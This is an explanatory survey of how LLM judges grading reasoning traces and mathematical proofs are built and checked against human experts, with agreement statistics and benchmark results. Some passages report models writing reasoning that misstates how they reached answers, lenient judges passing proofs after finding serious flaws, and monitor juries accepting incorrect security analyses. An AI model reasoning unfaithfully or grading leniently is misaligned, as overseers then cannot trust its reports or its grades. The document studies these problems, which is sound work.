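# Choosing and validating LLM judges that grade reasoning rather than answers

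## What does it mean to grade reasoning rather than answers?

Large language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Worked solutions to physics problems and written proofs are examples. The practice began in 2022 as a prompting trick, because models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*). Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write these steps without being asked.

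Experts can grade a model's output, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to do the grading. In outcome grading, the judge looks only at the final answer, normally by comparing it with a reference answer supplied as correct. In process grading, it checks whether the reasoning is sound and complete, regardless of the final answer.

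Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80, plus 8?" and the response is "15% of 80 is 10; 10 + 8 = 20; the answer is 20". The first step should give 12, and the second adds 10 and 8 incorrectly, but the two errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Outcome grading therefore passes the response, while process grading fails it at step 1.

### How often answers and reasoning come apart

Models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning often enough to matter. The DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school-level word problems. One version of the model learned from whether its final answers were right, and another learned from human-written solutions. They got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human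 annotators then read solutions that had reached the right answer and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The labels were noisy, and counting only errors that both annotators marked lowers these figures to 7.9% and 4.8%.

Correct answers seem more likely to come with invalid reasoning when problems are harder. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark in which the share of correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts the share at 50–69% for three small models (7–8 billion parameters), but that figure comes from an automated score with a chosen cut-off and deserves less weight than human labels.

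Outcome grading can also fail good work when the answer key is wrong. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. In many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the key was wrong.

### What "good reasoning" can mean

Process grading needs a standard, and "good reasoning" can refer to several different ones. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four groups. Small changes to the 15% example can illustrate these groups.

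Validity requires that each step follow from what came before, without errors, so "15% of 80 is 10" fails. Coherence requires that no needed step be missing. A trace that opened with "12 + 8 = 20" would contain nothing false, but a reader could not tell where the 12 came from. Groundedness requires that the facts match the question and any documents supplied with it, so a trace that began by computing 18% of 80 would fail even if its arithmetic were correct. Many graders also check facts against general knowledge. Utility is whether a step helps reach the answer. The statement that 80 is divisible by 16 is true but does not help.

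A step can fail one of these criteria and pass the others, so a single unexplained "reasoning score" is hard to interpret. Coherence is the most subjective of the four. Lee and Hockenmaier point to a trivial step, "A part of something is present in that something", that one dataset labels as necessary and another as unnecessary. A mathematician grading a proof faces the same problem when the author skips a line, and has to decide whether the missing step is obvious or is the whole difficulty.

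### Sound text and faithful text

All four criteria concern the text of the trace, whereas faithfulness concerns whether the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Some authors instead use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is a kind of soundness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from validity and proposes testing it by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A trace can have either property without the other. A model might retrieve "20" from its training data and then write a flawless derivation that played no part in the answer. Or it might really have computed 10 at the first step, in which case the trace is faithful but the reasoning is bad.

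There is good evidence that a model's readable, plausible reasoning can misstate how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of yes/no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. When asked whether the Ajay River (in India) lies south of the Salar de Arizaro (a salt flat in Argentina), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again in 126 of 200 attempts. The text did not mention that the order of the names had affected the answer. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The test is indirect, because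 a new wording might lead the model to recall different facts, but the researchers also found traces of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether LLM judges can identify which steps in a reasoning trace matter. They cut a trace off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters, on this measure, if adding it changes that proportion. In one geometry solution, two sentences of self-checking read almost alike, but only one changed the proportion, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Judges that read only the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. The best off-the-shelf judge scored one-ninth of the ceiling set by sampling noise. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half the ceiling on traces with wrong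 answers, but only 10–20% of it on traces with right ones.

The models in that experiment were fairly small, and a stronger judge might do better. A more basic reason not to read the result as a failure of process grading is that the judge of a proof has to assess logical necessity, which differs from measured importance. Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance, because the model would have reached the answer from any point in the trace.

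Sometimes the written reasoning does track the model's progress toward an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer partway through a trace. On easy, recall-based questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and a reader of the text gained accuracy at nearly the same pace for DeepSeek-R1, though the match was weaker for GPT-OSS.

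A judge that reads a model's reasoning grades the written argument, not the computation behind it. That is enough for many purposes, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know why the model did what it did. The text may also not be the original reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. A summary can leave out hedging and backtracking that a grader would want to see.

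### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model with grading instructions in its prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) lists the usual inputs as the question, one or more responses, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. A pointwise judge scores one trace alone, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. Pointwise scores can easily be converted into preferences and rankings, but not the reverse, because the better of two traces may still be wrong. Determining whether a particular solution is sound therefore requires a pointwise grade.

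A judge may pass or fail the whole trace, grade a single step given the steps before it, or identify the first wrong step. This last task, called localisation, requires more than detecting that there is an error. In the 15% example, a judge that fails the trace but identifies step 2 as the first wrong step has detected the error without locating it.

Another design choice is whether to show the judge the reference answer. In answer-blind grading, the judge must work out whether the steps hold without a reference to check against. A judge that sees the answer may check only whether the last line matches it, an effect that researchers have measured separately.

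A rubric judge works from an explicit list of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall score, from analytic ones, which score each criterion independently and may weight them. In the scheme that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and a "true" earns that criterion's weight. With the rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), the judge instead gives four marks from 1 to 5, for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. A rubric that gives the final answer too much weight is in effect grading the outcome. Suppose a rubric for the 15% question gives two points for finding 12, one for adding 8 correctly and one for stating 20. The flawed trace earns one point out of four. If stating 20 is worth six points instead, the same trace earns six out of nine.

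A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. It receives the problem and the steps so far and typically returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Some versions write a critique before they score, which makes them similar to prompted judges (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). The number can mean two different things. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it is the probability that the step is correct, but other developers train the model to estimate the chance that the solution will eventually reach the right answer. Only the first is process grading in the strict sense. After "15% of 80 is 10", a model of correctness should give a score near zero. A model of eventual success might reasonably give a higher score if solvers often notice the slip and recover, and training on the flawed trace would teach it that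 this step led to a correct answer.

Developers who train on correctness usually label only where the first error occurs, because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. For example, a later step such as "10 + 8 = 18" may add correctly but use a wrong number from an earlier step.

Some reasoning steps can be checked without a language model. A calculator can check arithmetic, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such mechanical checks wherever they exist, and treat rubric-based judging as a fallback that provides weaker evidence.

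### Who relies on the grades

Benchmark makers use LLM judges to compare models on work that can't be checked against a single short answer, such as proofs. Training pipelines use them at much larger scale. A developer can sample many solutions and keep the one that a process reward model scores highest, or use the scores as rewards to train the model to write solutions that score well. If the judge passes bad reasoning when its scores are used as rewards, it misreports quality and also trains the model to repeat the errors.

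People who oversee AI systems read reasoning traces, or have other models read them, to catch mistakes and misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of three OpenAI models on analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code, the trace, the graded model's answer and the reference answer. All three models accepted one analysis which claimed that embedded null characters would cause a memory overflow, which human reviewers rejected as technically impossible. Of the 34 analyses that humans had marked incorrect, the jury marked four incorrect and the rest correct or partially correct.

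### Counting a judge's errors

Measuring a judge requires a reference standard, a set of traces that humans have already labelled. Suppose experts have read 100 traces and found 20 flawed and 80 sound, and a judge then grades the same traces:

| | Experts: flawed | Experts: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: flawed | 12 | 4 |
| Judge: sound | 8 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

If flawed traces are the positive cases, sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that the judge flags, here 12/20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes, here 76/80, or 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 77.5%. The judge passed the other eight flawed traces, so its leniency rate is 8/20, or 40%.

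This judge's plain accuracy is 88%, which overstates how well it grades. A judge that passed every trace without reading it would score 80% on the same set, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

The choice of measure can decide which judge a developer picks. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety policy. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues argue that balanced accuracy is the better guide for comparing how often different models misbehave. However, it weights both kinds of error equally, which may not suit a training pipeline where rewarding bad proofs is the main concern, so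 it makes sense to report sensitivity and specificity too.

Authors disagree about which case is positive, so sensitivity and specificity can swap between papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct response as positive. Under that convention, the judge in the table has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, while its balanced accuracy is still 77.5%. All of these measures assume a pass-or-fail verdict. For marks on a scale, such as a proof scored out of seven, researchers more often report chance-corrected agreement with human graders.

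## How is a judge checked against human graders?

Researchers check a judge by using a statistic to compare its grades with a reference standard of human grades. The result can make a good judge look bad if the humans graded carelessly, or a useless judge look good if the statistic is the wrong one.

### Building the reference standard

Checking a judge against human graders starts with written definitions of each error, precise enough that two people would apply them to a trace in the same way. For example, "has a logical gap" is too vague, but "uses a number that neither the question nor an earlier step supplies" gives annotators something specific to look for. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) defines labels for reasoning behaviours that might lead a model to a stereotyped answer. Its "overthinking" label covers traces that return to the same answer options more than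 three times, a threshold chosen to make annotators more consistent.

A pilot then tests the definitions on a few traces. Two members of Ramineni's team labelled 12 traces and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the label that marks reasoning about the intent behind a question, kappa was 0. It rose to 1 after the team rewrote the guidelines, but the annotators had relabelled the same 12 traces. The second score therefore shows that they had settled those cases, and the team would need fresh traces to show that the new wording works. The pilot did not test another label, "missing logic", because it applied to none of the 12.

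For the main set, at least two people should label each trace without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. Someone then has to resolve their disagreements. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about audio, uses a third annotator to decide and discards the trace if all three labels differ. Discarding these traces makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the hardest cases, so a judge may do better on the benchmark than on ordinary work. The human annotators also started from labels written by two language models. In an audit, the annotators agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions, but the audit covered only traces on which the two models had agreed, which were probably easier.

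Flawed traces can be too rare for a random sample to contain enough of them. Ramineni and colleagues drew 80% of their traces from wrong answers, although the models they sampled got under 10% of the questions wrong. Sampling this way makes sensible use of annotators' time, but the resulting agreement figure does not apply to the models' usual mix of right and wrong answers.

### Natural and planted errors

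Some researchers label errors that models made on their own, while others plant errors in sound traces. A researcher could take a correct version of the earlier example, "15% of 80 is 12; 12 + 8 = 20", and change the first 12 to 10. The researcher then knows where the error is without paying an expert, and can compare the judge's grades for two traces that differ only in that error.

If the judge passes the altered trace, it has missed an arithmetic error. If it fails the trace, the result is harder to interpret, because the second step still uses 12 and the judge may have detected the mismatch without calculating 15% of 80. Planted errors often leave inconsistencies like this. They may also be cruder than the errors models make in practice, such as citing a theorem without checking one of its conditions.

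A tester can also plant the flaw in the question. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used a benchmark of mathematics problems made unsolvable by deleting information or adding a contradiction. One problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters that must also be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. A trace that treats this as an ordinary counting problem contains an error, but the label doesn't show which step is wrong.

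Natural errors better predict how many flawed traces a judge will accept in use, because they come in the kinds and proportions that models produce. But experts have to find them and will overlook some, and a newer model may make different ones. Planted errors are better for narrow questions, such as whether a judge checks arithmetic at all. Failing an easy planted test is strong evidence against a judge, but passing one is only weak evidence for it.

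### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of traces on which the judge and the human give the same grade. Suppose again that experts find 20 of 100 traces flawed. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random at its own usual rate. For the judge that passes everything, pₑ is (0 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.80) = 0.80. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

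A second judge flags 15 of the 20 flawed traces and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 sound ones. It agrees with the experts on 15 + 70 = 85 traces. It flags 25 traces and passes 75, so pₑ is (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.65, and kappa is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. Its percent agreement is only five points higher than that of the judge that passes every trace without grading it.

But kappa depends on how common flaws are. If the second judge grades 100 traces of which only four are flawed, and makes errors at the same rates as before, it flags three of the four flawed traces and 12 of the 96 others. Agreement rises to 87%, but kappa falls to 0.27. This happens in real data. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two pairs of LLM judges agreed with each other on about 91% of outcome grades, but their kappas were only 0.40 and 0.45. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports near-zero and negative kappas between humans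 and some judges of coding agents, and attributes them largely to the rarity of violations.

Kappa also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. The judge tabulated in the previous section caught 12 of 20 flawed traces and raised four false alarms, which gives it a kappa of 0.59. That is slightly higher than the 0.57 of the judge that missed five flawed traces, even though this one missed eight. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

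Some researchers prefer Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled labels. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched to it in *Judging the Judges* because of theoretical objections to kappa. In the worked example, the second judge still scores 0.57 under pi, but the judge that passes everything drops to −0.11.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 85%. The gap between the two figures probably overstates how much of the agreement is due to chance, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie. (With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.) Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but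 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, so a judge's agreement on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

For marks on a scale, quadratic weighted kappa counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of traces that the human marks i and the judge marks j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

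Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, asks only whether the two graders put the traces in the same order. If no marks are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a trace's two ranks and n is the number of traces. Mean bias is the average of the judge's mark minus the human's.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same judge. Suppose experts' marks for a set of proofs are spread evenly from 0 to 6 out of 7, and the judge always gives one point more:

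| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Mean bias | +1 point |

The judge never gives the same mark as the experts. If the pass mark is 6, it passes every proof that the experts gave 5. Someone who only wants to find the best proof could still rely on it.

Mean bias can hide errors that cancel out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 100 traces in which models weighed up sources. For the label "questions", which means the model doubts a source, the judge missed 11 cases that the human flagged and flagged eight that the human did not. The net difference is only three traces, but the two graders disagreed on 19. For "defers to", the disagreements were mostly in one direction. The judge applied the label to 79 traces and the human to 54, and their kappa was 0.39.

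### Human agreement as a limit

A judge's score against human labels also depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose each expert gives the right pass-or-fail verdict on 90% of traces, and experts err independently. A perfect judge would agree with one expert on only 90% of traces. Two experts would agree with each other on 82%, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A judge better than the experts can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not strictly a ceiling. But it does limit what can be concluded about the judge. If one expert mislabels 10% of traces, a perfect judge appears to make errors on those traces, and nothing in the data shows that the errors are the expert's. A judge that shared the expert's misconceptions might score higher than the perfect one. The majority verdict of three such experts would be a better label, right about 97%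 of the time.

A judge's agreement with humans means little unless we know how well the humans agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between a judge and an expert who both labeled what happens to a claim when a user disputes it. A second expert, who saw neither set of labels, reached 0.54 with the first. The distinction is evidently hard to draw, and the judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did. If the two experts had reached 0.90, the same 0.52 would count heavily against the judge. Experts do not always agree on proof grades or on the first faulty step in a physics solution either, so the same comparison matters there.

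### Single traces and model averages

Many studies grade traces only to compare models, so only each model's average score matters. A judge can be unreliable on single traces and still compare models well, because averaging cancels random errors but preserves differences between models.

A judge's average scores for models can correlate strongly with human averages even if the judge can't tell a model's better traces from its worse ones. Suppose the models' true averages have a variance of 1, and the human's and the judge's scores on each trace vary independently around the model's true average with a variance of 2. The correlation between their scores on single traces is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging over six traces per model reduces the variance of the random part to 2/6, and the correlation between model averages is 0.75. With 40 traces per model, it is 0.95.

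Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report both levels for a real judge. In their benchmark, ten models plan experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms drives a chemical reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mark each trace 0, 1 or 2 on several criteria, and the final score is their average, leaving out any mark that a judge gave its own model. Two researchers with chemistry expertise marked 60 of the traces, six per model, on two of the criteria. They did not know which model had written a trace or how the judges had scored it. The figures are Spearman correlations:

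| Criterion | Level | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and judge | Expert 2 and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how each mechanism would respond | Trace | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | Model | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Designing an experiment that tells them apart | Trace | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | Model | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

On prediction, the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, and all three correlations are higher at the model level than on single traces. Kuroki and colleagues set a threshold of 0.70 in advance for model-level agreement, and the judge meets it with both experts. On experimental design, the judge clearly agrees less with the experts on single traces than they do with each other, and at the model level it meets the threshold with only one of them. The model-level figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. The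 95% interval for the experts' model-level agreement with each other on design runs from −0.26 to 0.91.

The two LLM judges had a model-level correlation of 0.98 with each other on design, partly because this comparison used 40 traces per model instead of six. But two judges can also miss the same flaws, so their agreement with each other can't replace agreement with an expert.

The sample also provides little evidence about whether the judges fail the right traces. Both judges gave full marks for design to 21 of the traces that neither judge model had written, and the experts gave those an average of 1.95 out of 2. No trace received a double zero for design, so the sample does not test that result.

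A rank correlation is nearly useless when almost every trace earns the same mark. In an earlier check on 30 traces, Kuroki and colleagues found a trace-level correlation of only 0.28 between an author's marks and the judge's on whether models had updated their beliefs correctly. But most traces scored well on this criterion, and the average difference in marks was only 0.25 on the two-point scale.

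Averaging over many traces does not remove a bias that affects all of them. Thakur and colleagues found that judges of short trivia answers could agree with humans over 90% of the time and still be more than ten points off in the score they gave a model. If a judge is equally harsh on every model, the ranking does not change. One of their judges, Mistral 7B, had a modest Scott's pi of 0.66 but ranked nine models almost exactly as humans did, with a correlation of 0.98. A bias that favours some models over others is more serious, and an overall correlation may not reveal it. *AuthTrace* (2026) checked for this directly and reports that disagreements between its judge and a human annotator did not systematically favour any system.

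### What published validations support

*Filtered Reasoning Score* reports a fairly typical validation. Ten annotators scored 500 traces from 1 to 5 on each of the rubric's four criteria, without seeing the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge was within one point of the human on 78% of the 2,000 scores, and the rank correlation was 0.73.

The 78% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge that gave every trace a 4 would be within one point of every human mark from 3 to 5. The correlation is better evidence, since a judge that always gave the same score could not achieve it. But it pools nine models of very different ability, and telling a strong model's traces from a weak model's is easier than grading two traces of similar quality. Only one person marked each trace, so we can't compare the judge's agreement with humans to how well humans agree with each other. The annotators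 and the judge also both saw the reference answer, so they could agree without looking closely at the steps if both marked down traces with wrong final answers. The validation reasonably supports comparing averages over many traces, as the paper does, but not rejecting a particular solution because the judge gave it a 2.

Ramineni and colleagues validated each label separately, which is more informative. Against human labels on about 100 traces, their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached a kappa of 0.84 for spotting outside knowledge about demographic groups and 0.64 for overthinking. They dropped two labels with kappas below 0.3. One of these, "unresolved", had an accuracy of 77% but a kappa of 0.07, so they might have kept it if they had measured only accuracy. The published figures may slightly overstate the judge's agreement with humans, because they include traces used to choose the judge and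 its prompt.

The other dropped label was "missing logic", with a kappa of 0.18 and an accuracy of 49%. Judging by its name, this label is the closest of the eight to process grading. The judge was much better at detecting that a trace mentioned something or repeatedly changed course than that an argument lacked a step. One label on one dataset can't show whether judges in general have this weakness, but it is a good reason not to rely on a high average over many labels when only one of them matters.

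Xiros and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. On 100 traces, its kappa was 0.94 with each of two human annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.96. This is about as high as such agreement gets. However, the judge only had to decide whether a model had tried to solve a problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable, and was instructed in its prompt not to assess whether the reasoning was correct. The result supports using the judge to sort traces by the position they take, but is no evidence that it can tell a sound solution from an unsound one.

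A validation also covers only the kind of trace the humans graded. When Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told nine models to work through the reasoning steps in the rubric, prediction scores rose for all nine, with no clear change in how often the models identified the right mechanism. The models may have reasoned better in a way that didn't help them find the mechanism, or the prompt may have led them to write what the rubric rewards without reasoning better. The expert marks can't show which happened, because the experts graded only traces written under the original prompt.

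### Do separate scores measure separate things?

A rubric with several scores may not distinguish between different flaws in a trace. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score traces from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, justification of the answer, and overall quality. Every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.9, so they analysed only the overall score.

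*Filtered Reasoning Score* reports a similar pattern. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, its scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, and ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four criteria. Factuality correlated less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Some traces from one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, scored 5 for factuality but 2 for faithfulness and utility, because they made no false claims but became repetitive.

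High correlations between scores for different qualities have two possible explanations. The qualities may really go together, since a model that struggles with a problem tends to skip steps and contradict itself in the same trace. Or the judge may form one general impression and base every score on it, which psychologists call a halo effect when people do it. In *Brittlebench*, that impression could partly reflect whether the model's answer was right, because the judge's prompt included the correct answer, along with an instruction to ignore whether the model had reached it. Romanou and colleagues support the scores by showing that they were higher when the answer was right, but a judge that was partly grading the answer would produce the same pattern.

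Planted errors can help separate the two explanations. Deleting a necessary step from a sound proof should lower its completeness score and leave its clarity score mostly unchanged. If every score falls by the same amount, the rubric's scores are all measuring the same thing. It may also help to ask for each score in a separate prompt, as Kuroki and colleagues did, so that the judge can't see its other scores.

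## How closely do judges match experts on mathematical proofs?

Much of the best evidence on how well LLMs judge reasoning comes from mathematical proofs. Proof problems often have no short answer to compare with a key, so a grader has to read the argument. Mathematicians can grade proofs fairly consistently because they largely agree on what makes a step valid and because olympiads give them marking schemes and a scale from 0 to 7.

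*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), an early test, had experts grade 11 models' attempts at that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The experts gave o3-mini's attempts an average of 0.9 points out of 42. When o3-mini graded the same attempts, with a correct solution and the marking scheme in its prompt, it gave them an average of 19.5. The Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, followed later in 2025. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the estimate that human graders agree on about 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts.

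### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 272 university mathematics problems from ten fields, at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

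The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. A proof that leaves a small point unjustified gets 0.9 and passes, while one with a small, isolated mistake gets 0.75 and fails, even though the two kinds of proof are fairly similar.

Seven judges then graded the same proofs using a rubric for each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted the rubrics and the experts had revised them. The judges did not receive a reference solution, but a detailed rubric can contain much of one. For example, one problem asks for a path through a graph, with each successive point in a given set. Its rubric lists the sets the proof should define, the bound it should prove by induction and the arithmetic that should follow.

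| Grader | Proofs passed | Leniency rate | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall, but it still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. The reported rates imply that it agreed with the experts on about 82% of proofs, with a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.56. The experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

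DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancelled out. In 1,000 proofs with the same mix of quality, it would wrongly pass about 128 and wrongly fail about 83. Its pass rate would be only 4.5 points too high, but more than a fifth of its verdicts would be wrong.

Some of the wrongly passed proofs were probably near misses that the experts had scored 0.75, but others were clearly bad. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and the experts gave 0 to solutions that "proved" it anyway. Nearly every judge gave such solutions 0.9, even though they relied on invented algebraic facts. In another problem, one direction of an "if and only if" statement was false, and a solver gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample correct but gave the solution only 0.75 because the question had asked for a proof.

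Besides missing errors, judges also give credit to proofs after finding serious flaws in them. GPT-5.2 Pro identified that one solution's central construction did not work and still gave it 0.5. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to responses that contained only the question and an error message. In the main experiment, the judges had to give a score before explaining it, which might have encouraged careless grading. But when Gonzalez and colleagues looked at runs in which judges could write a critique, the judges often identified a serious flaw and then passed the proof. Asking for a pass or fail instead of a score did not remove the leniency either.

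#### Differences between fields

The judges' errors varied widely by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 lower than the experts, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower. The 0.36 gap is a worst case; across all fields, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.90 and the experts averaged about 0.80.

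Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges are too lenient toward arguments about discrete structures, and that in complex analysis they mark proofs down for omitting steps an expert would accept as routine. A simpler cause may also be that the solvers did much worse in combinatorics than in complex analysis. A judge that gives almost everything a high score will overrate proofs most in a field where most of them are bad. If nearly all the proofs are good, few can be overrated, so most errors will be scores that are too low. Comparing leniency rates within each field would help separate these explanations.

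#### Formatting and rubrics

Two of the judges also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with a higher density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to write formulas. The correlation between score and LaTeX density was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was −0.04 for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores followed the experts' most closely, which suggests that the other two judges' preference wasn't simply due to better proofs containing more formulas. Even a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

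In a second round, a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67, and its leniency rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely grade by their own standards for a good proof rather than by their instructions.

The small changes in the judges' scores support that conclusion, but they leave open whether better rubrics could improve agreement. The experts had graded only with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly should have agreed with them less.

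### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues built a smaller test, Trojan-Bench, by planting errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. For each new version, they chose a target mark at random and added errors that should reduce the score to that mark under the marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. An error in a fundamental step lowered the mark more because later steps depended on it.

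Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues also use a lower threshold of 0.70, which comes from guidance on automated scoring in education.

Twenty models served as judges. Most graded the solutions under two conditions, one with the reference solution and marking scheme and one with neither. The table shows a selection of the results. Each final mark is the average of the marks from 16 attempts, rounded to a whole number. A positive bias means the judge gave higher marks than the experts on average.

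| Judge | Weighted kappa with both | Bias with both | Weighted kappa with neither | Bias with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (thinking) | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
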